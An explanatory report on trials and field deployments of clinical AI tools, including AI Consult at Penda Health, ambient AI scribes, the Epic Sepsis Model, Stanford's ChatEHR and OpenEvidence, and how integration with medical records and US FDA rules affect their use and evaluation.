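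The models were also much less accurate at choosing what to do next. Alone, they chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Even if better communication had closed that gap, many people would still have received the wrong advice. Nobody in the study was actually ill, so the results may not carry over exactly to real patients. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

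MYCIN's blinded test used prepared summaries, so it resembles the first column of the table. Nobody measured the equivalent of the second column. MYCIN's tedious questions had one advantage over a chatbot, because they kept users from forgetting to mention a symptom such as a stiff neck.

### Doctors with a separate chatbot

Doctors know which facts matter, so they should leave out fewer of them when describing a case to a model. Goh and colleagues' 2024 randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested doctors with a stand-alone chatbot. The doctors who had the chatbot gained little from it, although the model alone scored high. Bean and colleagues cite a similar study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI did by itself.

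Doctors in these studies made too little use of good advice, but more recent trials have found that doctors also accept bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with a model's answers and its cited sources. The researchers did not tell them that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but relied on some of the wrong answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which wrong suggestions from a language model worsened doctors' diagnoses, even though these doctors had been trained in AI.

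It is difficult for a doctor to do better than an accurate model. In the skin study, the model was right on 86.4% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 such answers and mistakenly overrules one in ten of the correct ones. The doctor would overrule almost 9 correct answers, and would have to correct 9 of the 14 wrong ones to match the model. If the model were right 95% of the time, the doctor would overrule 9 or 10 correct answers and have only 5 wrong ones to correct, so the doctor could not match the model.

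Even if doctors are fairly sensible, we should therefore expect a gap between a model's score alone and its score with a doctor, and the gap may widen as models improve. It doesn't follow that doctors should defer to the model on a ward, because they often know something about a real patient that the model does not, whereas a written question contains everything needed to answer it.

### AI Consult: a check that runs inside the record

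Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three attempts to put advice into Penda's electronic medical record.

The first, in 2019 and 2020, used decision trees for some common conditions. Together with other quality work, it raised adherence to guidelines from the national level of 40% to over 90% within a year. Hand-written rules could evidently change practice when they were part of the record, but they covered only a few of the problems patients came with.

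In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model and could comment on any visit. A clinician clicked a button in the record and chose what to get feedback on. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and often did not act on advice that was correct. So in January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that needs no click:

1. The clinician fills in the record as usual. On leaving an important field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medication, the record system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. It adds instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good responses.
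2. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or leave alone. Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.
4. The clinician decides whether to change anything. After a change, the check runs again.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. At first the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It added the green tick later because clinicians had been waiting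 to see whether a warning was coming.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table gives the reduction in errors relative to the group without the tool, with 95% confidence intervals:

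| Type of error | First month | Main period, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it, so either many errors remained or the raters were strict. When two raters assessed the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was only modestly better than chance (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

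### Why the results depended on coaching

During the study, the software also ran silently for the clinicians without the tool and recorded the alerts they would have received. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did.

Penda responded in March by appointing respected colleagues in each clinic to coach the others, presenting real cases in which an alert had helped, and telling clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their colleagues'. Some clinicians had been writing up visits later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which for some was a major change. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

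The software was in the medical record from the first day, but it had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment until managers coached staff in using it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of coaching, because Penda also fixed slow responses and removed unsuitable alerts during the first month. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

The first month also showed the risk of not checking that clinicians can see the alerts. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible then, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

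Clinicians seem to have learned from AI Consult, much as doctors may have learned from INSPIRE's prompts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and did not fall in the group without it. But clinicians with AI Consult spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it, even though they did not have to retype information to get its advice.

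The raters judged quality only from what the clinician had written, and the tool encouraged longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), which can make the same care look better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A second trial at Penda, with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult again, using GPT-4o and a stronger measure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the design or analysis.

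The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Both groups used the same electronic record, but only one had AI Consult switched on. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis.

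Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it.

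The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice that clinicians may ignore. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

As in the first study, the written records improved. An expert panel was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when clinicians had the tool. Yet several specific decisions hardly changed. With the tool, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% without it, and they did not find or treat more high blood pressure. These groups of patients were small, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that part of the improvement was in the notes rather than in the care.

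The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. In 71.6% of cases, the panel thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the alert was unjustified. Trained staff with a tool built into the medical record behaved similarly to the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' study, who failed to use correct suggestions.

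This trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are closer to what a clinic would get by switching on such software without encouraging staff to use it. However, the company where it took place already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have spent the previous eleven weeks learning from AI Consult, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

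The tool can still help individual clinicians. Njeri, a clinical officer who spoke to Michigan Public (2026), credits it with helping to catch a heart defect in an infant who would otherwise have gone home. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

### Tools that listen and write the note

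AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note for the doctor to edit. The versions in these trials were meant to document the visit, not to advise on it. They take over a task that doctors already have to do, as ONCOCIN did when it began printing progress notes.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two AI scribes or continue their usual practice for two months. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Afshar and Baumann report a trial of 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, who were randomly assigned to start using a tool called Abridge in one of three waves. Those still waiting to start served as the comparison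 group.

| Trial | Tool | Use | Time spent on notes | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Nabla | 29.5% of visits | 9.5% less than control (1.8 to 17.2) | Slight improvement, could be chance |
| Lukac and colleagues | Microsoft DAX Copilot | 33.5% of visits | No clear change (1.7% less) | Slight improvement |
| Afshar and Baumann | Abridge | 71% of notes (median) | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | Improvement |

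The time savings are small for software that writes the whole draft, partly because use was low. If Nabla saved time only in the 29.5% of visits where doctors switched it on, it must have cut the time per note in those visits by roughly a third. But doctors may have chosen the visits that suited it best, so it might save less time per note if they used it in every visit.

Other trials and reviews are broadly consistent with a modest effect. Sucharitrak cites a third randomised trial, by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which two tools reduced burnout and time spent on notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, pooled the evidence on time and could not rule out zero saving.

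The effect on burnout is harder to explain, because doctors using DAX Copilot felt less exhausted although they saved almost no time. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a study at several sites whose senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, also thinks the time saved is too small to account for the fall in burnout. Perhaps listening to a patient is less tiring without typing. The doctors also knew which group they were in, and in Wisconsin they had to be willing to use the tool, so some of the improvement may reflect their enthusiasm for it.

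Studies without a comparison group are even harder to interpret. In one such study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of using an AI scribe.

Doctors in the Los Angeles trial said the notes "occasionally" contained inaccuracies that mattered clinically. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common mistakes, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, and there was one mild safety event. The Wisconsin team used another language model to score 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness.

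*AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* reports a less favourable comparison by the US Veterans Health Administration. The researchers had 11 tools and 18 clinicians write notes from the same kind of recorded visit, and the tools' notes were consistently worse. Clinicians probably take more care over a note for a study than over one at the end of a long day, but the result still supports the researchers' advice to treat the tools' notes as drafts.

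Unlike MYCIN's users at Stanford, the Wisconsin hospital had money at stake. It had been paying people to take notes remotely for 250 clinicians. By early 2026, only 35 clinicians still had remote note-takers, saving $4.4 million, and 556 had the AI tool. Someone has to keep monitoring the tool, because the vendor can change the software without notice. Afshar and Baumann describe a system that compares measures of documentation and use every two weeks and starts an investigation if they drift.

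Note-taking tools could eventually supply the information MYCIN had to ask for, since their recordings capture much of what a patient says and some of what a doctor notices. However, none of these trials passed the recordings to a model that gave advice.

### Testing the same model with and without the record

These trials do not show how much access to the medical record contributes by itself, because none of them gave clinicians the same model with and without that access. Bean's participants used a model with no record to connect to it, while the control groups at Penda worked without a model. Results were poor when Bean's participants typed to the model and better at Penda, but the record may not explain the difference, because the users, tasks and measures of success also differed.

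The two versions of AI Consult come closest to a fair comparison, but they don't test access to the record either, because both worked from what the clinician had entered in it. The main change was that the second version ran automatically, so its wider coverage is evidence for building a model into the clinician's workflow, not for giving it access to the record. Penda also never randomised clinicians between the two versions.

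A better trial would separate the steps at which good advice can get lost. Roughly, the share of cases in which correct advice affects the decision is:

share of cases in which someone consults the model × share of consultations that produce correct advice × share of correct advice that the user follows

In the study by Bean and colleagues, everyone had to use the model. The model suggested a relevant condition in about 69% of cases and users adopted the suggestion in about half of those, which gives about 1 × 0.69 × 0.50 = 0.34 for naming a relevant condition. The first version of AI Consult was used in only about 60% of cases. Automatic delivery should mainly raise the rate of use, access to the record the rate of relevant suggestions, and coaching the rate at which users adopt them.

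Researchers could measure these effects by randomising clinicians to four groups: no model, a separate chat window, the same window with the patient's record already loaded, and automatic advice during the visit. The last three groups would need the same model, instructions and training. Comparing the two chat windows would show the effect of data integration, and comparing the second chat window with the automatic advice would show the effect of workflow integration.

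The researchers would have to record which important facts reached the model, whether its advice was right, and what the clinician did with it. They would also have to count how often clinicians followed wrong advice, because a record can contain an outdated drug list or a mistaken diagnosis that a doctor typing in the case would have left out. Raters should judge the care from a recording of the visit, so that they don't mistake better notes for better treatment.

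Showing an effect on patients' health would require a much larger trial. Calculations after the second Penda trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as Agweyu and colleagues enrolled.

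## Field studies of AI tools in hospitals

The trials of language models did not settle how much a connection to the patient's record helps by itself. Evidence from hospitals that have already used AI tools is rougher, but it covers cases the trials do not. Clinics in Thailand struggled to use an accurate Google model for eye disease. Hundreds of hospitals in the United States installed a sepsis model that was built into the record but performed badly. Stanford now lets its staff ask questions about a patient's record using a language model called ChatEHR, while many American doctors type their questions into a separate tool, OpenEvidence.

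### An accurate model in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients can go blind if nobody notices in time. In the Thai clinics, a nurse photographed the retina, made a first assessment and sent the photograph to an ophthalmologist. Nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs, and patients could wait weeks for the ophthalmologist's answer. In laboratory tests, Google's deep-learning model graded such photographs about as accurately as specialists, and it could give a result during the visit.

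For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that used the model. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with Thailand's health ministry.

The model worked less smoothly than the laboratory results suggested. Clinics often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the model rejected about a fifth of the images. This was a sensible precaution, but the nurse then had to retake the photograph or refer the patient to a specialist, who might be a long journey away, even if the patient's eyes were healthy. Photographs also had to be uploaded for grading, so a slow connection held up the whole queue.

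Beede and colleagues found that the obstacles were the lighting, the internet connection and the way clinics organised a screening day, none of which a test on stored photographs can reveal. Typing was not the problem, since the model needed only a photograph, and a link to the patient's record would not have helped.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then reported a larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, with 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, so it still performed well outside the laboratory. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes the study as the programme's first use of the model in real time.

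The result does not show that Google had solved the problems the nurses described. The study began in December 2018, well before Beede and colleagues published, and accuracy does not measure how long patients queued. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some because of unusable photographs or poor eyesight. Regional specialists also checked every photograph, which was a prudent safety measure in a study, but a programme that kept doing this would save them little time.

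### A connected model that performed badly

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. MYCIN dealt with a closely related problem, bacteria in the blood, which are a common cause of sepsis. But the Epic model read its data from the record, updated each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold, so they did not have to consult it.

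Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

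The difference came largely from how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs. A model like this can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which does not help the doctor. The Michigan team therefore discarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that did not matter to patients or hospitals.

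Data integration made this error easier to make. MYCIN had only the facts a doctor typed in, whereas a model that reads the whole record also receives evidence of doctors' own decisions, which its developers can mistake for early signs of disease.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

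Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The new version uses a stricter clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. All four had adjusted it to their own patients beforehand. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold in each place so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

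| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed (score out of 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts for each case within 12 hours | Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

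The new version outperformed the first version everywhere. On the same patients, the first version's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84, and 7–14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Staff would still see many false alarms. Of 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 involve sepsis that the model has a chance to predict. At the 60% setting it catches 25 of these and misses 16. It also flags 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163 people, so about seven in eight flagged patients do not have sepsis.

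Performance looks somewhat worse with the last column taken into account. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began in that window. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases. This limit depends partly on how fast the hospital can draw and analyse blood, which changing the model won't fix.

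### Local validation and silent running

The thresholds in the table show why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's test. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it catches at 14. Local validation means testing a model on the hospital's own patients, using a definition of the outcome that its doctors accept. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without this validation.

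The simplest kind of study tests the model on old records. This is quick, but old records are tidier than live ones. For example, a laboratory result may be recorded under the time the blood was taken, even though nobody could see the result until two hours later. The model then appears to predict sepsis from information it would not yet have had.

Silent running avoids this. The hospital connects the model to live data and stores its predictions without showing them to clinicians. After some weeks or months, the hospital compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. It also learns how many alerts each ward would have received per shift, and whether data arrive late or not at all. Staff can then choose a threshold and decide who will respond to an alert before anyone depends on the model.

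Hiding the output also keeps the test fair. Doctors who see an alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics because of it. The study of Epic's second version counted a patient as having a suspected infection when a doctor had ordered both, so an alert could prompt orders that helped it count as correct. An alert could also lead to early treatment that prevented sepsis, and then count as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts, so the old version ran silently while the new one triggered the alerts. The number of sepsis cases did not rise after the switch, which suggests that the bias was small.

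Silent running will be harder for small hospitals. Suppose a hospital treats 3,000 patients during the test and 2% of them develop sepsis. If the model catches 36 of the 60 cases, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 72%. The hospital would have to run the test for much longer, or pool its results with those of similar hospitals, to learn whether the model is good enough.

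A hospital has to switch the alerts on to learn whether staff will act on them and whether patients will benefit, because even a long silent test can't show either. It should preferably do this for a randomly chosen part of the hospital, as Penda Health did with AI Consult.

### How ChatEHR gets the record to the model

MYCIN ran at Stanford on a research computer with no link to the hospital's data. Stanford has now built a language model into its patient records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to give staff access to language models. In January 2024 Stanford opened SecureGPT, a secure website where staff could use several companies' models with patient data. Staff had to copy and paste the data from the record, and the developers concluded that this limited its use for long or complicated histories.

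ChatEHR removed the copying. It works in this way:

1. A clinician opens a ChatEHR tab inside the patient's record and chooses which kinds of data to include and how far back to go.
2. The software gathers the notes, test results, orders and, if wanted, records from other hospitals. It handles most of these in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data.
3. It counts the tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) and selects a model that can take that many. If the record is too long, it splits the record into pieces, has them processed in parallel and combines the answers. The longest histories run to 20 million tokens.
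4. The model receives the record and the clinician's question, with a standing instruction to use only facts from the record and to state when the answer is not there.
5. The answer appears in a chat window, usually within 20 seconds, and the clinician can rate it.

ChatEHR can take up to 50 seconds on a large record, and most of that time is spent assembling it. More than half of sessions include data from other hospitals. One pathologist had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node without reaching a firm diagnosis when ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from elsewhere that pointed to the answer.

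The same software also runs seven "automations", which apply fixed instructions to many patients' records without anyone typing a question. One looks for patients who could move to a less intensive unit, and another looks for infections after surgery.

### Approval, monitoring and errors at Stanford

Stanford Health Care has required a common review for its AI projects since 2023. The review sorts projects by risk, examines whether they are fair, useful and reliable, and sets out how staff will monitor them. The ChatEHR team gave 15 users access to the tool's chat window in January 2025 and had expanded access to about 150 by June. In July the team analysed the summaries ChatEHR had written for these users, and in August it presented the findings to the hospital's executives. With the executives' permission, the team opened the tool on 9 September to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians,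 who first had to watch a training video about checking the answers.

Automations are easier to test because the task is known in advance. Clinicians label a set of real cases with the correct answers for each automation, and the team tests it on those cases again whenever a company changes or withdraws the underlying model. The team also records failures, asks clinicians whether they agree with the results and tracks what the clinicians do next. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice care suggestions they reviewed, and 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred to hospice.

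Hospitals cannot run a chat tool silently, because it produces nothing until a clinician asks something. Stanford therefore relied on the small pilot and on analysing conversations afterwards. Shah and colleagues sampled a tenth of the conversations from the first twelve weeks and checked the 719 summaries in them against the patients' records. The summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the record did not support, of which 1.60 contradicted the record, such as a wrong laboratory value, and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

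These numbers are fairly high for a tool that is supposed to repeat what is already in the record. In the pilot, the errors often concerned the order of events, numbers or who had done what, and any of these could matter. Another language model checked the summaries, so some of the errors may not be real and others may have been missed. The team also did not count the errors in summaries written by busy doctors. Only about 5% of users gave ratings, so the ratings add little.

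Access to the record did not guarantee usable output either. In two earlier pilots with the same kind of access, two thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight of those for nurses at the end of a shift were.

### Use and cost of ChatEHR

After about three months, 1,075 people had completed the training, some 729 had used the chat window in at least two different weeks, and about 100 used it on a given day, a modest start among 7,000 clinicians. The often-quoted figure of 23,000 sessions is probably too high, since Shah and colleagues also report 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers over roughly the same period. Use has since grown, and Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

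Each question costs about $0.16, or about $1,500 a month in total. Shah and colleagues set this against estimated savings of $2.2 million a year, which assumes that 100 people ask three questions a day and save ten minutes each time, at a doctor's wage of $120 an hour. Nobody measured the time saved. If a doctor spends five of the ten minutes checking the answer, as the training video recommends, the saving halves. A doctor who skips the check saves the full ten minutes but leaves any errors uncorrected. Shah and colleagues expect checking to decline as people get used to the tool, and plan to link each fact to its place in the record.

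Their estimate for the whole system is $6 million in the first year. Much of this comes from the automation that moves suitable patients to another unit, which frees beds for new admissions and brings in at least $2.4 million a year. The cost of $1,500 a month excludes the staff who spent about a year and a half building ChatEHR. Stanford has software engineers and AI researchers in its IT department, and a hospital that lacks them would have to buy a similar system or go without.

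### OpenEvidence: a separate tool that doctors took up

OpenEvidence answers medical questions from the published literature and cites its sources. Until recently, most doctors used it as a stand-alone tool, on a phone or in a browser, and typed in the information it needed.

In October 2026 *JAMA* published the first large study of its use. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Over that period, more than 950,000 American clinicians submitted about 270 million queries. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) reports that 556,200 of them were physicians. About 90% of each month's users returned the next month.

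Harvard researchers led the study, but the data came from the company's own logs, and three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, according to a French-language summary, *OpenEvidence* (2026). Surveys are a more independent check, and their figures are lower and less consistent, ranging from about a third to about half of American doctors. Currier (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report of a survey in which 45% of 1,000 physicians used the app. In a 2026 survey of hospital doctors at one academic centre, 51.9% did, according to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* puts the share at 36%, compared with 83% for ChatGPT.

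These doctors choose to type into a separate program, which does not fit well with the usual explanation of MYCIN's failure. However, they type much less than MYCIN's users had to. A MYCIN consultation required 50 or 60 answers about one patient, while an OpenEvidence user can ask a single question and decide what to include. OpenEvidence also covers all of medicine, so doctors have reason to use it often enough to form a habit.

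It also replaces work that doctors already did. Common Sense Family Doctor describes a study from around 2000 in which 103 family doctors had 1,101 questions while seeing patients. They looked for answers to only 36% of them, mostly by asking colleagues or consulting printed material, and spent less than two minutes on average. In a 2022 study, online sources could answer 93% of such questions, but about a third took more than five minutes. Doctors already wanted quick answers to their questions, but few seemed to want MYCIN's advice on antibiotics.

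It is much less clear whether the answers are good enough. The *JAMA* study did not measure their accuracy or their effect on patients. Just over half of the queries were about a decision on a particular patient. Doctors asked about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis (33.1% against 13.9%), yet most published tests of such tools use diagnosis or exam questions. Many doctors also asked about topics outside their specialty, where they are less able to spot a mistake. Among surgeons, 70% of queries were on non-surgical topics. In a small 2025 study, physicians rated OpenEvidence's recommendations highly for five common conditions, but found that the advice mostly supported what the doctor already planned to do.

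OpenEvidence is now moving into hospitals' electronic record systems. The University of Texas Medical Branch connected it in March 2026. UTMB (2026) reports that its clinicians open it from within the record with their usual hospital login, and that users and queries have both grown strongly since. The growth is weak evidence that integration increased use, because use was already rising across the country. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company offered the connection free to every US hospital on 3 December 2026. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) says the offer covers any record system and includes an agreement with the hospital on handling patient data.

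### Integration and performance side by side

| Tool | Where its data come from | Place in the workflow | Who checks it | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's eye model | Photograph taken by a nurse | Added retakes, referrals and delays | Specialists checked every image in the later study | 94.7% accurate in clinics |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | The record | Automatic alerts | Each hospital, if it chose to | AUC of 0.63 at Michigan |
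| ChatEHR | The record | A tab that clinicians choose to open | A dedicated hospital team | 2.33 unsupported claims per summary |
| OpenEvidence before 2026 | Typed question | A separate app | Mainly the individual doctor | Accuracy in practice unknown |

A hospital needs an AI tool that both performs well and fits into its work. Google's model fitted poorly into the clinics and Epic's first model performed poorly, and neither helped patients as much as its makers had hoped. Epic's problem was harder to notice. A nurse in Thailand knew at once that a photograph had not uploaded, but at a hospital with the Epic model, alerts kept arriving and everything appeared to work. It took a study of tens of thousands of hospital stays to show how many cases the model missed. Integration can therefore hide poor performance, because nobody has to decide that the tool is worth consulting.

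ChatEHR and the Epic model both read the patient record, but they differ in institutional integration, because Stanford tested ChatEHR on its own patients before the general release and continues to check it for errors. Stanford therefore knows roughly how often ChatEHR's summaries are wrong, though this doesn't make them accurate.

ChatEHR and OpenEvidence differ mainly in the task they do. ChatEHR's model is instructed to stick to the patient's record and not to draw on general medical knowledge. OpenEvidence supplies that knowledge, but it is a separate app and has only the patient details that the doctor types in. Without the record, it is almost impossible to tell whether a patient has recently had chemotherapy, whereas a doctor can ask about the usual dose of a drug in one sentence. MYCIN needed both medical knowledge and detailed facts about the patient, which made it unusually dependent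 on a connection to patient records.

OpenEvidence also shows that a tool can spread without hospitals integrating it. When doctors choose an app for themselves, the hospital may not know what they asked, what answer they received or whether they followed it. Even if most of the answers are right, this widespread use falls short of safe deployment because nobody can notice a pattern of errors. Connecting the app through the hospital could help, but only if the hospital uses the connection to monitor it.

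### US rules on decision-support software

How a hospital connects a tool can also affect whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use the kind of medical information that clinicians normally discuss, and it must support their decisions instead of replacing them. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

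Google's eye model would fail the first condition because it analyses photographs. The fourth condition matters most for language models and favours tools that show their sources. MYCIN's developers gave a similar reason for letting doctors type WHY.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Since the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It remains stricter about urgent decisions, where a clinician has no time to review the reasoning behind a recommendation. The 2022 guidance listed an alert for possible sepsis as an example of a device.

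The same model could therefore fall under different rules within one hospital, depending on how it is used. It may well be exempt when it answers a doctor's question and cites the relevant notes, but probably not when it scans every patient's record and sends urgent warnings. Some automatic advice may also be exempt, since a prompt about a routine prescription can leave the doctor time to read the reasons. But a hospital that wants warnings to reach staff within minutes may need a product that the FDA has reviewed, or may have to settle for one that shows them only when somebody opens it.

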